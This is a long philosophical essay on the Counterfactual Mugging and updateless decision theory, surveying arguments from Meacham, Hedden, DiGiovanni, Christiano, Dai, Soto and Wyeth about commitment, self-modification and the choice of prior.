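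In an online discussion, one participant argued that this gap doesn't matter. Anyone who thinks about the mugging in the abstract hasn't yet seen the coin land, and can see that paying is the better policy on average. The point of decision theory is to think ahead, the participant said, so we should decide now to pay. A second participant accepted this for future muggings, but asked about someone who meets Omega without having thought about it before. They argued that citing the average can't persuade that person, because the average includes the $10,000 from heads, and whether to count that money is the question. The first participant replied that leaving the money out also begs the question, since only an updateful agent treats "tails" as a reason to leave it out.

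The loss is harder to dismiss if Omega wants something other than money. The second participant imagined losing a hand because Omega would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. The first still thought this was a good deal, and compared it to giving up a hand for someone who would risk great harm to save your life. This comparison won't persuade an agent that cares only about what actually happens, because that person exists and will benefit, while the Ada who saw heads doesn't exist.

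### Rewards for foolishness

The second premise is false without some restriction, because a predictor can reward any disposition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an Omega that pays millions to people who believe Paris is in Ohio. It might be worth changing yourself to believe this, but the belief would still be false. Carlsmith concludes that arguments from self-modification need to be more specific, perhaps by covering only problems that are "fair" in some sense.

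Demski and colleagues call a problem fair if an agent's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. This definition excludes the Omega that rewards a belief but includes the Counterfactual Mugger, who doesn't care why Ada would pay. We could therefore restrict the second premise to problems in which the outcome depends on the agent's policy. The updateless rule with fixed values would then pass, and Ada's procedure would fail. But a defender of refusing could restrict the premise further, to Yudkowsky's action-determined problems, which give a causal agent no reason to replace itself. Showing that refusers do worse in the wider class doesn't settle which restriction is right, because refusers can answer that Omega is rewarding a disposition to act irrationally, as causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem.

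Refusers can also appeal to a principle that the philosopher Will MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each option would give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. By this principle, Ada should keep her $100 once the coin has landed tails.

Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but not decisive, partly because of Parfit's hitchhiker. In this case, you are stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver who predicts people accurately will take you to the city only if he foresees that you will withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him. He can't make you pay once you arrive. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you will keep the money, so he leaves you to die. Carlsmith would be happy to pay. In the desert, he would even strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay, and he asks why we shouldn't learn to keep commitments without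 one.

That is a good reason to want the ability, but the hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who pays, whereas Ada gets nothing in return for her $100. As Carlsmith notes, gratitude and promise-keeping may also affect our view of the hitchhiker. Someone could therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

### When a rule should recommend itself

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a more careful version of the second premise. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending if the rule rates the behaviour of agents who follow it as highly as any other behaviour. We shouldn't expect this of a rule in every case, and Meacham gives three exceptions:

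- **Faulty beliefs later.** Someone knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather follow a rule of always betting on heads.
- **Different values later.** Someone cares about the happiness of others but expects to care only about money one day. She would rather her later self followed a rule that promotes happiness.
- **Failure to follow the rule.** An alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but expects to drink if she goes. She rates going and staying sober above staying at home, although her rule tells her to stay at home.

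In these cases the person has a reason to want different behaviour, but the rule she follows is not at fault.

The exception for changing values covers an Ada with observation-revised utility, so her wish to rewrite herself beforehand is not evidence against her decision rule, though we can still object to her values. The exception does not cover an Ada with perception-based utility, because her utility function stays the same and she updates by ordinary conditioning.

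Meacham thinks a rule is open to criticism if it fails to recommend itself to an agent of this second kind. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets only $1,000. An agent that would take only the large box whatever it saw usually gets $1,000,000. Before seeing the boxes, the evidential agent would therefore rate the other agent's behaviour above its own.

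### The ability to bind oneself

Another defence of refusing is to blame Ada's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, develop this defence for a problem they call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed time. She can take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

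Meacham assigns the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for Eve, and expulsion a value of −10. Her total is 0 if she takes nothing, about 0.999 if she takes the first ten pieces and stops, and 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes them all. But whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her increases her total. If she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she should take it, and the same reasoning applies to every piece.

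Arntzenius and colleagues accept that this Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite line of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. None of the advisers makes a mistake, and Arntzenius and colleagues don't think rationality requires anything more of the sequence as a whole. In their view, the world punishes people like Eve "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". An Eve who could bind herself would commit to stopping after some large number of pieces.

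They don't discuss the Counterfactual Mugger, but Ada can be defended in the same way. If she could bind herself before the toss, she would commit to paying. If she can't, she refuses, and we can say she lacked a useful ability without saying she reasoned badly. Her position is easier to defend than Eve's in one respect, because Eve's choices are certain to end in disaster, while Ada loses nothing by refusing if the coin landed tails. Her way of binding herself can also be much less reliable than Eve's. If Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would still end up with infinitely many. If Ada's commitment made her pay with probability x, and Omega gave her the prize with the same probability, the commitment would be worth 4,950x dollars.

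Meacham rejects this defence, which relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. But an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the original one. Omniscience would be useful too, yet we don't excuse a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

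The defence would work if no rule could do better without binding, since nobody can be at fault for missing an impossible result. Meacham therefore constructs a rule that does do better, committal decision theory. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem, and let c₀ and u₀ be the agent's initial credences and utilities. The value of a strategy is

V(S) = Σ{w} c₀(w : S) u₀(w),

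where c₀(w : S) is the initial probability of world w given S, read either causally or evidentially. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for the present problem. It needs no earlier plan and no special willpower. This is close to the updateless rule, and it lets Eve stay in the Garden.

The formula makes Ada pay under both of Dai's designs if we use her credences and utilities from before the toss and before Omega examined her. Meacham also describes a version that combines the agent's current utilities with its best estimate of its initial credences. With perception-based utility Ada still pays, because her utility function hasn't changed. With observation-revised utility she refuses, because this version uses the values she has after hearing "tails". In that case, a rule designed to imitate earlier commitments makes her pay only if it also restores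 her earlier values.

One objection to paying is that Ada would be acting on credences she no longer has. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory is right about what is reasonable, and that we should instead judge a rule by whether its advice seems correct. By that test, Satan's Apple counts heavily against the standard theory, because Eve foresees a disaster and still makes the choices that lead to it. It is much less clear that the mugging counts against the theory, because many people think Ada should keep her $100. Committal decision theory also has awkward results, such as that the alcoholic should go to the bar. Meacham's criticism therefore removes a general defence of the standard theory's bad results, but people still dispute whether refusing Omega is one of them.

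### Earlier and later selves

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we judge what is rational, we should treat two time-slices of one person (that person at two different moments) no differently from time-slices of two people. This contradicts our assumption so far that the Ada who wants to become a payer and the Ada who refuses ought to agree because they are the same person.

Hedden begins with an apparent counterexample. Frank, a physicist, believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, although he has learned nothing new. He seems irrational, but a dozen physicists at a conference hold a dozen different views and may all be rational. Hedden explains the difference by noting that the physicists have presumably seen different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same. If the physicists shared all their evidence,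 they too would have to agree to be rational.

Hedden holds that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed or will believe at other times, and that your opinions about your own beliefs at other times play the same role as your opinions about other people's. In one argument for this, a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but we can know what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe without settling that, because we need to know only what evidence she has. Hedden also argues that what is rational for you depends on your perspective, and that your perspective consists entirely of your present mental state.

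The paper deals with belief, not action, but its idea extends easily to Omega. Suppose Omega will give Ada $10,000 after heads if Ben would pay $100 after tails. Before the toss, Ada would want to make Ben someone who pays. If he refuses after tails, nobody would call him irrational just because she wanted him to pay. If Ada's earlier self stands in the same relation to her later self as Ada does to Ben, her earlier wish doesn't make her later refusal irrational either.

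This comparison suits some versions of Ada better than others. An Ada with observation-revised utility has different values before and after she hears "tails", so her two selves want different things, as Ada and Ben do. An Ada with perception-based utility has the same utility function throughout, but her later self knows more. We normally defer to someone who shares our goals and has better information. The earlier Ada would trust the later one about how the coin landed, but would still want her to act as if she didn't know. This is strange, and it happens because Omega rewards Ada for what she would do with the information.

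*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* uses a similar comparison to defend causal agents that depart from their best plan, as in Newcomb Insurance. Such an agent should treat its future acts as it would another player's acts in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player alone can bring about cooperation.

Other philosophers think a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with its present preferences. Andreou surveys several arguments for this in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, but these don't apply to Nesov's original problem because Ada never made a plan. According to others, we should first judge ways of deliberating, and then act on a beneficial one even when doing so goes against our preferences. These might apply to Ada, but they rely on the step from procedures to acts that refusers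 reject.

### Losses that only an earlier self can foresee

DiGiovanni defends updating even when it leads to a certain loss. One of the examples in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is a pair of bets for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. On Sunday, before the toss, she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. (DiGiovanni states the stakes with a small variable amount, here set to $1.)

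| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bets on waking | −$19 | +$12 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected value of $1.50. When Beauty wakes, the self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she reasons evidentially, she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings after tails, so betting seems to be worth 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12, or about $1.67. She therefore accepts every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

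DiGiovanni says this loss doesn't show that Beauty chose badly. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't, she has only the second bet to decide about when she wakes. Someone choosing both bets together would reject the pair, but given her beliefs the second bet is favourable whether or not she took the first.

The same reasoning applies to the mugging. An agent that can commit to paying should do so, but DiGiovanni thinks an agent "born into" the problem need not pay, because it was never in a position from which refusing looks like a loss. DiGiovanni considers the reply that, as a basic principle, decisions should be best by some prior, but sees no reason to accept it. The heads outcome was once as likely as tails, but it didn't happen. DiGiovanni admits that this won't refute someone who finds the principle compelling in itself.

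The argument is stronger for Ada than for Beauty. Beauty was there on Sunday and is $2 poorer at the end. Ada hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and she loses nothing if she refuses after tails. One could therefore think that Beauty makes a mistake and Ada doesn't.

### When both sides of the coin pay

A variant proposed in an online discussion makes refusing costly whichever way the coin lands. Omega asks Ada for $100 after either result, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result.

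| Ada's policy | Total after heads | Total after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Participants called this the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Each Ada does $100 better by refusing, whatever the other would do, but both do better if both would pay than if neither would. An updateless agent with fixed values that count both outcomes always pays. An updateful causal agent never pays because after tails, for example, it reasons that the prize depends on what it would have done after heads, which its present choice can't affect.

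The proposer took this as evidence that caring about counterfactual selves is more rational. Unlike the original argument for paying, this argument doesn't average over outcomes that didn't happen. An agent that cares only about the actual outcome ends up with $0, while a payer in the same situation ends up with $9,900. The refuser can still say that Omega rewards irrational people, but no longer that refusing costs nothing in the real world. Guaranteed Payoffs also gives less support for refusing here, because Ada may not know when she chooses whether the $10,000 is coming.

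Yet an agent doesn't have to care about the other outcome to pay. If Ada reasons evidentially, her payment after tails may be good evidence that she would also have paid after heads. She pays if paying raises the probability of the prize by more than one percentage point, since 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. One objection is that the two Adas see different things, so their choices might not be correlated. But they differ only in which side of the coin they saw, and Omega makes them the same offer, so one percentage point is a low threshold. The argument works even with perception-based utility, because the $10,000 would arrive in Ada's own stream of rewards.

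With observation-revised utility, the result depends on whether Ada expects her counterpart to choose as she does. After tails she cares only about the tails outcome, which has a prior weight of one half. Paying only after heads is worth 5,000 to her, always paying 4,950, and never paying zero. If she could choose for both Adas, she would have the other one pay and keep her own $100. The Ada who saw heads would choose the reverse, so each refuses and neither gets anything. If Ada assumes they will choose alike, her only options are always paying and never paying, so she pays.

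One participant, who had rejected most other arguments for paying, found this one satisfactory because it needs so few assumptions. The participant thought it showed that an agent which never considers counterfactuals fails by its own standard, and that considering them only in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma is an unprincipled compromise. But an updateful evidential agent considers them only in such cases without making any exception to its usual reasoning. It pays in the symmetric version because paying is evidence of money it may actually receive, and refuses in the original because it can't receive any after tails. The symmetric version therefore gives Ada a good reason to consider what she would have done after heads when her own payoff depends on it, but no reason to value money that she would have received only after heads.

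The proposer also tried to turn the original mugging into a certain gain by adding a side bet on the coin, made at even odds before the toss. If Ada is a payer, she bets $5,050 on tails.

- **After heads,** she receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, so she gains $4,950.
- **After tails,** she wins the bet and pays Omega $100, so she again gains $4,950.

For any bet a refuser makes on the coin, a payer can adjust her own bet to finish $4,950 ahead of him whichever way it lands. This turns the average gain from being a payer into a certain one. But another participant objected that Nesov's problem gives no warning, and that anyone who knew enough to arrange the bet could also commit to paying. The side bet therefore strongly supports the first premise when Ada has been warned, but it doesn't help her decide what to do if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

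### A dispute about a word?

Perhaps the two sides mostly disagree about what "rational" means. In an interview, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that this was largely true of the dispute over updating, though not of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. People who build AI systems want to know what decision procedure to put in a machine. Christiano thought causal theorists should agree, if pressed, that causal decision theory would be a bad choice for a machine because building one that used it would have bad consequences. Many philosophers ask instead which act is right for an agent already in the situation. They can say that Ada should refuse and also that she should have become someone who pays.

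Carlsmith largely agrees. Everyone accepts that it is better to be the sort of person who pays, and that you should commit to paying if you can. The remaining question is whether to call paying rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition it was rational to acquire. Carlsmith doubts that much depends on the answer, but thinks such cases can still create a real conflict in someone who has to act.

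In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes using "decision theory" for the question of which choices are rational and "commitment theory" for the question of how we should bind our future selves. Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to a past self, and needn't claim that paying is rational. Schmied thinks this leads to the same behaviour as functional decision theory, without our having to say that our choices affect the past or that other versions of us exist.

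Schmied offers this mainly to start a conversation, and doesn't think it can replace the usual theory. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the proposal, later argues that the full view does need metaphysical commitments. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so readily, because it is one of our main words for what we ought to do. Dai would rather look for an account on which we can always do what is rational, and thinks that conceding we should make our future selves irrational would abandon that search too early.

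The proposal works well for someone who has sincerely made the commitment, although one reader noted that a person who recites the words may find out only in front of Omega how binding they are. It helps less if Ada has never made one. When she hears "tails", she has no promise to keep, and making one now would cost her $100 and gain her nothing from this toss. Two people could agree about every consequence of being a payer, and about how to use the word "rational", and still disagree about whether she should pay.

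## Which values and which prior the successor should keep

If Ada decides to rewrite herself to follow the updateless rule, she has to give her successor a fixed utility function and a fixed prior. But Ada has been changing as she learns. With observation-revised utility, she has cared about fewer and fewer people since she woke up, and with perception-based utility, her probabilities have changed. She therefore has to pick a date and give her successor the values or probabilities she had then.

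### Freezing and rewinding

*Where do selfish values come from?* describes two options for an agent whose concern has narrowed. The agent can freeze its values as they are now, or rewind them to an earlier point.

Suppose Ada has observation-revised utility and wakes behind Door 1, while Ben wakes behind Door 2. Omega tosses its coin, and whichever way it lands, a machine copies both of them and puts one copy of each in a red room and the other in a blue room. Counting both results of the toss, Ada's prior contains eight people, and four of them are Adas. She makes three observations: she is behind Door 1, the coin landed tails, and her walls are red. Each observation halves the number of people she cares about.

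Ada now gets three offers. Omega asks for its usual $100, and if the coin had landed heads, it would have given one of the Adas $10,000. She can also give up one unit of pleasure so that the Ada in the blue room gets two, or so that Ben gets two.

| Ada uses the values she had | Who counts | Pays Omega | Gives to the Ada in the blue room | Gives to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | The Ada in the red room after tails | No | No | No |
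| Before she saw her walls | Both Adas after tails | No | Yes | No |
| Before she heard "tails" | All four Adas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Before she read her door | All eight people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Ada judges by her present values, she freezes them. Any earlier set would make her give things up for people she no longer cares about. Freezing is also better than leaving herself unmodified, because her next observation would narrow her concern again. If the machine is going to copy her again tomorrow, she cares today about both of the people she will become, and freezing her values means she will still care about both after the copying. She therefore becomes one of Dai's agents with fixed, world-based values. She will pay Omega for tomorrow's toss but not for today's, which is the limit of self-modification that Nesov pointed out.

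Each row of the table describes a fixed utility function, so an updateless agent with any of these functions would choose to keep it. Reflective consistency therefore gives Ada a reason to stop changing, but no reason to prefer one stopping point over another.

Dai thinks people may not have to judge by their present values. An artificial agent would evaluate its decision theory with that same theory, whereas people evaluate themselves by something mysterious that we call "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and undo the changes. If they undo all of them, they end up in the bottom row and are no longer selfish.

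That result depends on the values the agent started with. Dai's observation-revised agent starts out caring about everyone, so it returns to caring about everyone. If Ada had started with Nesov's instruction to look after the person her brain sits in, used it once to identify that person, and kept that person as her target, she would have no impartial values to return to.

An agent with perception-based utility has no earlier concern for others to restore, but returning it to an earlier prior can have a similar effect. Suppose Ada goes back to a prior under which she is equally likely to be behind either door, and chooses what the person behind Door 1 should do. As in the copying case, giving away two units is then worth more to her than keeping one, so she gives, although she still cares only about what she will experience.

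Dai also mentions a third option, keeping an "irrational" decision theory because we value having one that isn't too alien. He didn't choose among the three in 2011, and said in 2024 that his position was essentially the same.

### Conflict among future selves

It is easier to see why someone might regard the narrowing as a mistake if it is a change of values and not just the arrival of information. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that it is a change of values. Suppose that at seven o'clock he thinks a bell has an even chance of ringing at eight. If one version of him must stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the one who will hear the bell or the one who will hear silence. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the one who heard silence.

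One could say that he cared about himself all along and has only learned which world is real, so Christiano changes the example. Somebody duplicates him at seven and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell rings in only one city. He knows all this before the copying and cares about both copies, but after the bell each copy cares mostly about itself. One could still say that he always cared about "the real me", but then the meaning of that phrase has changed, which Christiano thinks is equivalent to a change in values.

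He compares such a person to a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. The Monday creature would like to prevent the change. But the Tuesday creature isn't irrational to pursue joy, and its predecessor's different goal gives it no reason to go back to creating beauty. In the same way, a selfish person who sees that a transparent box is empty stops caring about the versions of themselves who saw a full one. The versions who saw different boxes then work against each other, which their common predecessor would have paid to prevent.

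Christiano sees the predecessor's values as a reasonable compromise among the people it might become. If your preferences will randomly become either A or B, it is worth giving something up to make them a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. In the bell example, that mixture is the preferences you already have.

A reader agreed that preventing the change would be good, but doubted that trade was the main reason, because future selves who are similar and reason evidentially can often make mutually beneficial trades without any rewriting. The reader thought that fixing your values mostly adds two other things: it affects which future selves come to exist, and it forces those well placed to help to give to those well placed to receive, so some selves predictably lose.

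In the version of the mugging where Omega makes its offer on both sides of the coin, both Adas gain if both pay. In Nesov's original problem, one Ada only pays and the other only receives. The earlier Ada would bind the later one because of the gains from trade, but those gains don't give the later one a reason to pay if she is unbound and cares only about herself.

When Dai asked about copies, Christiano said that, if possible, he would want to resolve to keep caring about them after learning which one he was. He didn't particularly want to rewind changes that had already happened, but he thought moral and decision-theoretic arguments were strong enough here to restore a high degree of altruism towards one's copies. Restoring that altruism would move Ada some way down the table without any rewinding.

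Another reader objected that if our future selves are separate agents, making them keep our values looks a lot like brainwashing. Christiano agreed that we should generally respect our successors' values, and he leaned towards being generous about the kinds of change people have gone through over past millennia. He thought this case was unusually clear because the present values already account for all the possible successors.

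### Today's prior or a teenager's

The choice of date also came up in Dai and DiGiovanni's 2024 exchange about whether most agents will descend from ones that gave up updating.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent may have good reason to become updateless from now on. He says it should then use the prior it has at the time of the change, which reflects everything it has already learned. For a selfish agent, this corresponds to freezing.

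Dai asked why the present should have this privilege. Suppose the conscious part of your mind could become updateless at any time, but you aren't yet sure that this is a good idea. You resolve that if you eventually find good philosophical reasons for it, you will make the change using today's prior and not the one you have by then. Nothing seems to prevent you from doing so. But when the day comes, you might reflect that at fifteen you would have made the same resolution about the prior you had then, if you had known about updatelessness. You didn't make it because of a historical accident, which you can now correct by acting as if you had.

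The choice of prior can affect whether Ada pays. Suppose she learned at twenty that a coin had landed tails, and Omega asks for its $100 when she is forty. She refuses if she adopts the prior she has at forty, but pays if she adopts the one she had at fifteen. There is also no clear reason to stop at fifteen. If she keeps going back, she may reach a prior that leaves open which person she is, and she would then give the two units to Ben. Rewinding her prior that far has much the same result as rewinding her values.

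DiGiovanni replied that he saw no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor, choosing between plans before knowing who he would be, might regard his updating as a mistake, but he said that wasn't his perspective. He would be wrong by his own standards only if the evidence didn't support the beliefs he had formed from it. He also doubted that the resolution would achieve much. If the aim is to cooperate with agents who know roughly what you know today, your decisions may no longer be closely correlated with theirs by the time you act.

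DiGiovanni also argues that intending to do something doesn't bind your later self to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't bind other people to follow it. Ordinary resolutions work because the later self usually has its own reasons to keep them. Once you have worked up the will to go to the gym, going home feels like a waste, and if you promise to keep a friend's secret, your conscience will trouble you if you tell it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine having a similar motive to leave money in a box he can see into. He worries that people who follow such "commitments" give things up without getting the benefits, because they could have decided otherwise.

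If Hedden is right about time-slices, Ada has no special duty to keep the probabilities she had yesterday, let alone those she had at fifteen.

According to Dai, "the prior you have at the time" would be the obvious answer if people ran a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function. Since people are instead guided by ideas, including philosophical ones, a later argument might convince them to choose the prior from another date. DiGiovanni agreed with this description of people but didn't think it counted against his view. His answer gives the regress a natural end, because people can only choose from their present standpoint. But a person who already thinks the narrowing was a mistake is also choosing from the present standpoint, and may choose to go back to an earlier prior.

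### Coins made of mathematics

So far, Ada has been uncertain about how a coin landed, but she may also be uncertain about mathematics. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega can use whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. Ada may give the two equal probabilities because she hasn't calculated the digit, but a better reasoner could calculate it without observing anything new about the world.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an artificial agent that writes a program to deal with Omega on its behalf. The agent cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will have as much computing power as it needs. If the digit is even, Omega asks the program for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if the program would have paid. The agent only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a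 bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With a probability of one half for each, the bet is worth the usual $4,950 on average, so the agent writes a program that pays.

The program then works out that the digit is even, and pays anyway. To be reflectively consistent without writing a separate program, the agent seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that no calculation changes. It would have to keep paying even if the answer became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

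The date at which it fixes this prior can again decide the matter. Suppose it first does some of the calculation and becomes 99.9% sure that the digit is even. The policy of paying is then worth

0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90,

so an agent that fixes its logical prior at that point refuses. It would have paid if it had fixed the prior before starting the calculation.

A commenter in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that the problem is well defined if the agent checks the digit. If the digit is in fact odd, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid after verifying that it was even. But an agent that calculated correctly would have found that the digit was odd. Omega could ask what the agent would do if its calculation went wrong, but that question is about an agent with a faulty calculator. The version with a separate program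 partly avoids the difficulty, because the agent decides what the program will answer before anybody does the calculation.

Anyone who thinks the agent should pay at first but not forever has to say when it should stop. *In defense of open-minded UDT* defends a form of UDT that can revise its prior when it thinks of possibilities the prior left out. In the discussion, a reader suggested that the agent might stop paying on the day it would have found out the digit if Omega had never appeared. The post's author wasn't sure that the agent should be able to discover the digit correctly at all. The agent will presumably end up discovering that the digit is even in the imagined world where it is even, and that the same digit is odd in the imagined world where it is odd.

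DiGiovanni says the argument from commitment fails for fixed logical priors, among other cases, because he never had an earlier self who knew no logical facts and wanted to bind him. This objection is strong for 2 + 2 = 4, which Ada can hardly remember not knowing, but weaker for the millionth digit of pi, which she may have spent her whole life not knowing.

### A race to commit first

One way to give an agent a logical prior is to have a small, quick process choose its later policy, as Garrabrant proposes. Dai proposed something similar in 2011 and later explained what was wrong with it. If the early process gets too little time, its logical probabilities are unreliable and it may choose a terrible policy. If it gets too much time, it learns facts that weaken its position in bargaining with other agents. When several people build such agents, each builder has a reason to shorten the early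 process so that their agent commits before the others.

The game of Chicken shows the danger. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver can commit to going straight without looking, or wait to see whether the other driver has committed. Suppose that a waiting driver swerves if the other has committed, and that two waiting drivers both swerve. If the chance that the other driver has committed is r, then

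- committing is worth 3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r,
- waiting is worth 2(1 − r) + r = 2 − r.

Committing is better whenever r is below 1/12. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has committed, committing is the best policy by their own prior, so both commit and both get −10.

Martín Soto, who had been working with Abram Demski on formal versions of logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that problems of this kind are common wherever agents interact strategically. In a game of Chicken, the other driver can exploit you if your move depends on theirs, but you may crash if it doesn't. Even thinking about the other driver's likely move gives you information, so if you fear being exploited, you have a reason to commit before thinking much.

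Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide, before it learns the facts, which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will make this choice differently and may fail to coordinate.

Soto gives an example where the choice is easy. If you know you will only ever need a digit of pi to answer a question on a television quiz, you can plan to calculate it, answer the question and forget it. In every other situation, you keep the advantage of not knowing it. Usually, though, we can't foresee which situations we will face or what a piece of knowledge will be good for. An agent that learns too little will have bad policies, but it can be exploited if it lets its actions depend on too much information.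 Soto thinks no general rule removes this trade-off.

He mainly asked whether superintelligent AI systems could rely on updatelessness to coordinate. He thought it less likely than not that they would settle on the same high degree of it and avoid these races. For real agents, he favours a compromise in which the small process that chooses policies keeps learning, but much more slowly than the agent that carries them out. Such an agent might pay the Counterfactual Mugger for a long time and then stop.

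### Is there a best prior?

In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that no prior is the best one to commit by in every situation. Any sensible agent that plays Chicken against a rock will swerve, since the rock certainly won't. If some ideal theory determined a unique outcome for every game, two agents that both followed it would have to do equally well against each other. With the payoffs above, they would get 2 each by swerving, while the rock would get 3 against either of them.

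Kosoy described agents that begin by demanding the best result they could hope for, then lower their demands until some group can secure what its members demand. How fast they lower them depends partly on their priors. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, identical agents of this kind all end up cooperating. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may get to defect while the other two cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

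A designer might therefore want to give a successor a stubborn prior, but whether that helps depends on what the other designers do. Kosoy concludes that the choice of prior is subjective, because agents with a given prior do well in the kinds of universe that the prior favours. Dai said this would be an unsatisfying answer.

### Priors that are simply wrong

A prior may also be bad because it is inaccurate. Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that a prior which fails to capture something about reality is just a mistaken belief. Agents that update can often correct the mistake, and Wyeth expects those with reasonable priors to agree eventually. An updateless agent keeps choosing its policy by the old probabilities, even after seeing what is wrong with them.

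Suppose that Ada fixed her logical prior when she was 99% sure, because of a slip in her arithmetic, that some digit of pi was odd. The digit is even. Omega asks her for $100 if it is even, and would have given her only $2 if it were odd and she were a payer. At even odds, a policy of paying would lose $49 on average. By Ada's prior it is worth

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = $0.98,

so she pays. She may since have found the slip and proved that the digit is even, but she still pays. If Omega makes the same offer every day, she loses $36,500 a year for the sake of prizes in a world that she knows to be impossible. An updateful agent would check the digit once and keep its money. Wyeth would not build a robot that could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

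Wyeth also asks how far back an updateless agent's commitments should go, and found no agreement among the many researchers he talked to. On the strongest view, they go back to before the agent existed, since somebody may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have to choose its policy as if it knew nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Wyeth doubts that any prior would make this safe, though he would be interested in one that made nearly all commitments look bad until the agent became intelligent.

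His alternative is the successor that an evidential agent would build for itself, using everything it knows at the time. Such an agent wouldn't try to honour commitments it might have made when it knew less. It would also have to do some mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, so it would probably begin with better logical beliefs.

Wyeth admits that this may only move the problem. If the agent can edit itself from the moment it starts running, it may fix its policy while it still knows almost nothing. He thinks it is unsafe to let any newborn agent, whatever its decision theory, modify itself unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it. An evidential agent could also go through a long series of increasingly strange modifications, which may make the result hard to understand.

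Dai no longer fully endorses UDT either, though he still prefers it to any other specific proposal he knows. He wants his future self to follow something like UDT only if he thinks it is right at that time, not because he committed to it earlier. He is more strongly opposed to building UDT into AI systems that would use it until they decided to stop, which they would never do if UDT is reflectively consistent.
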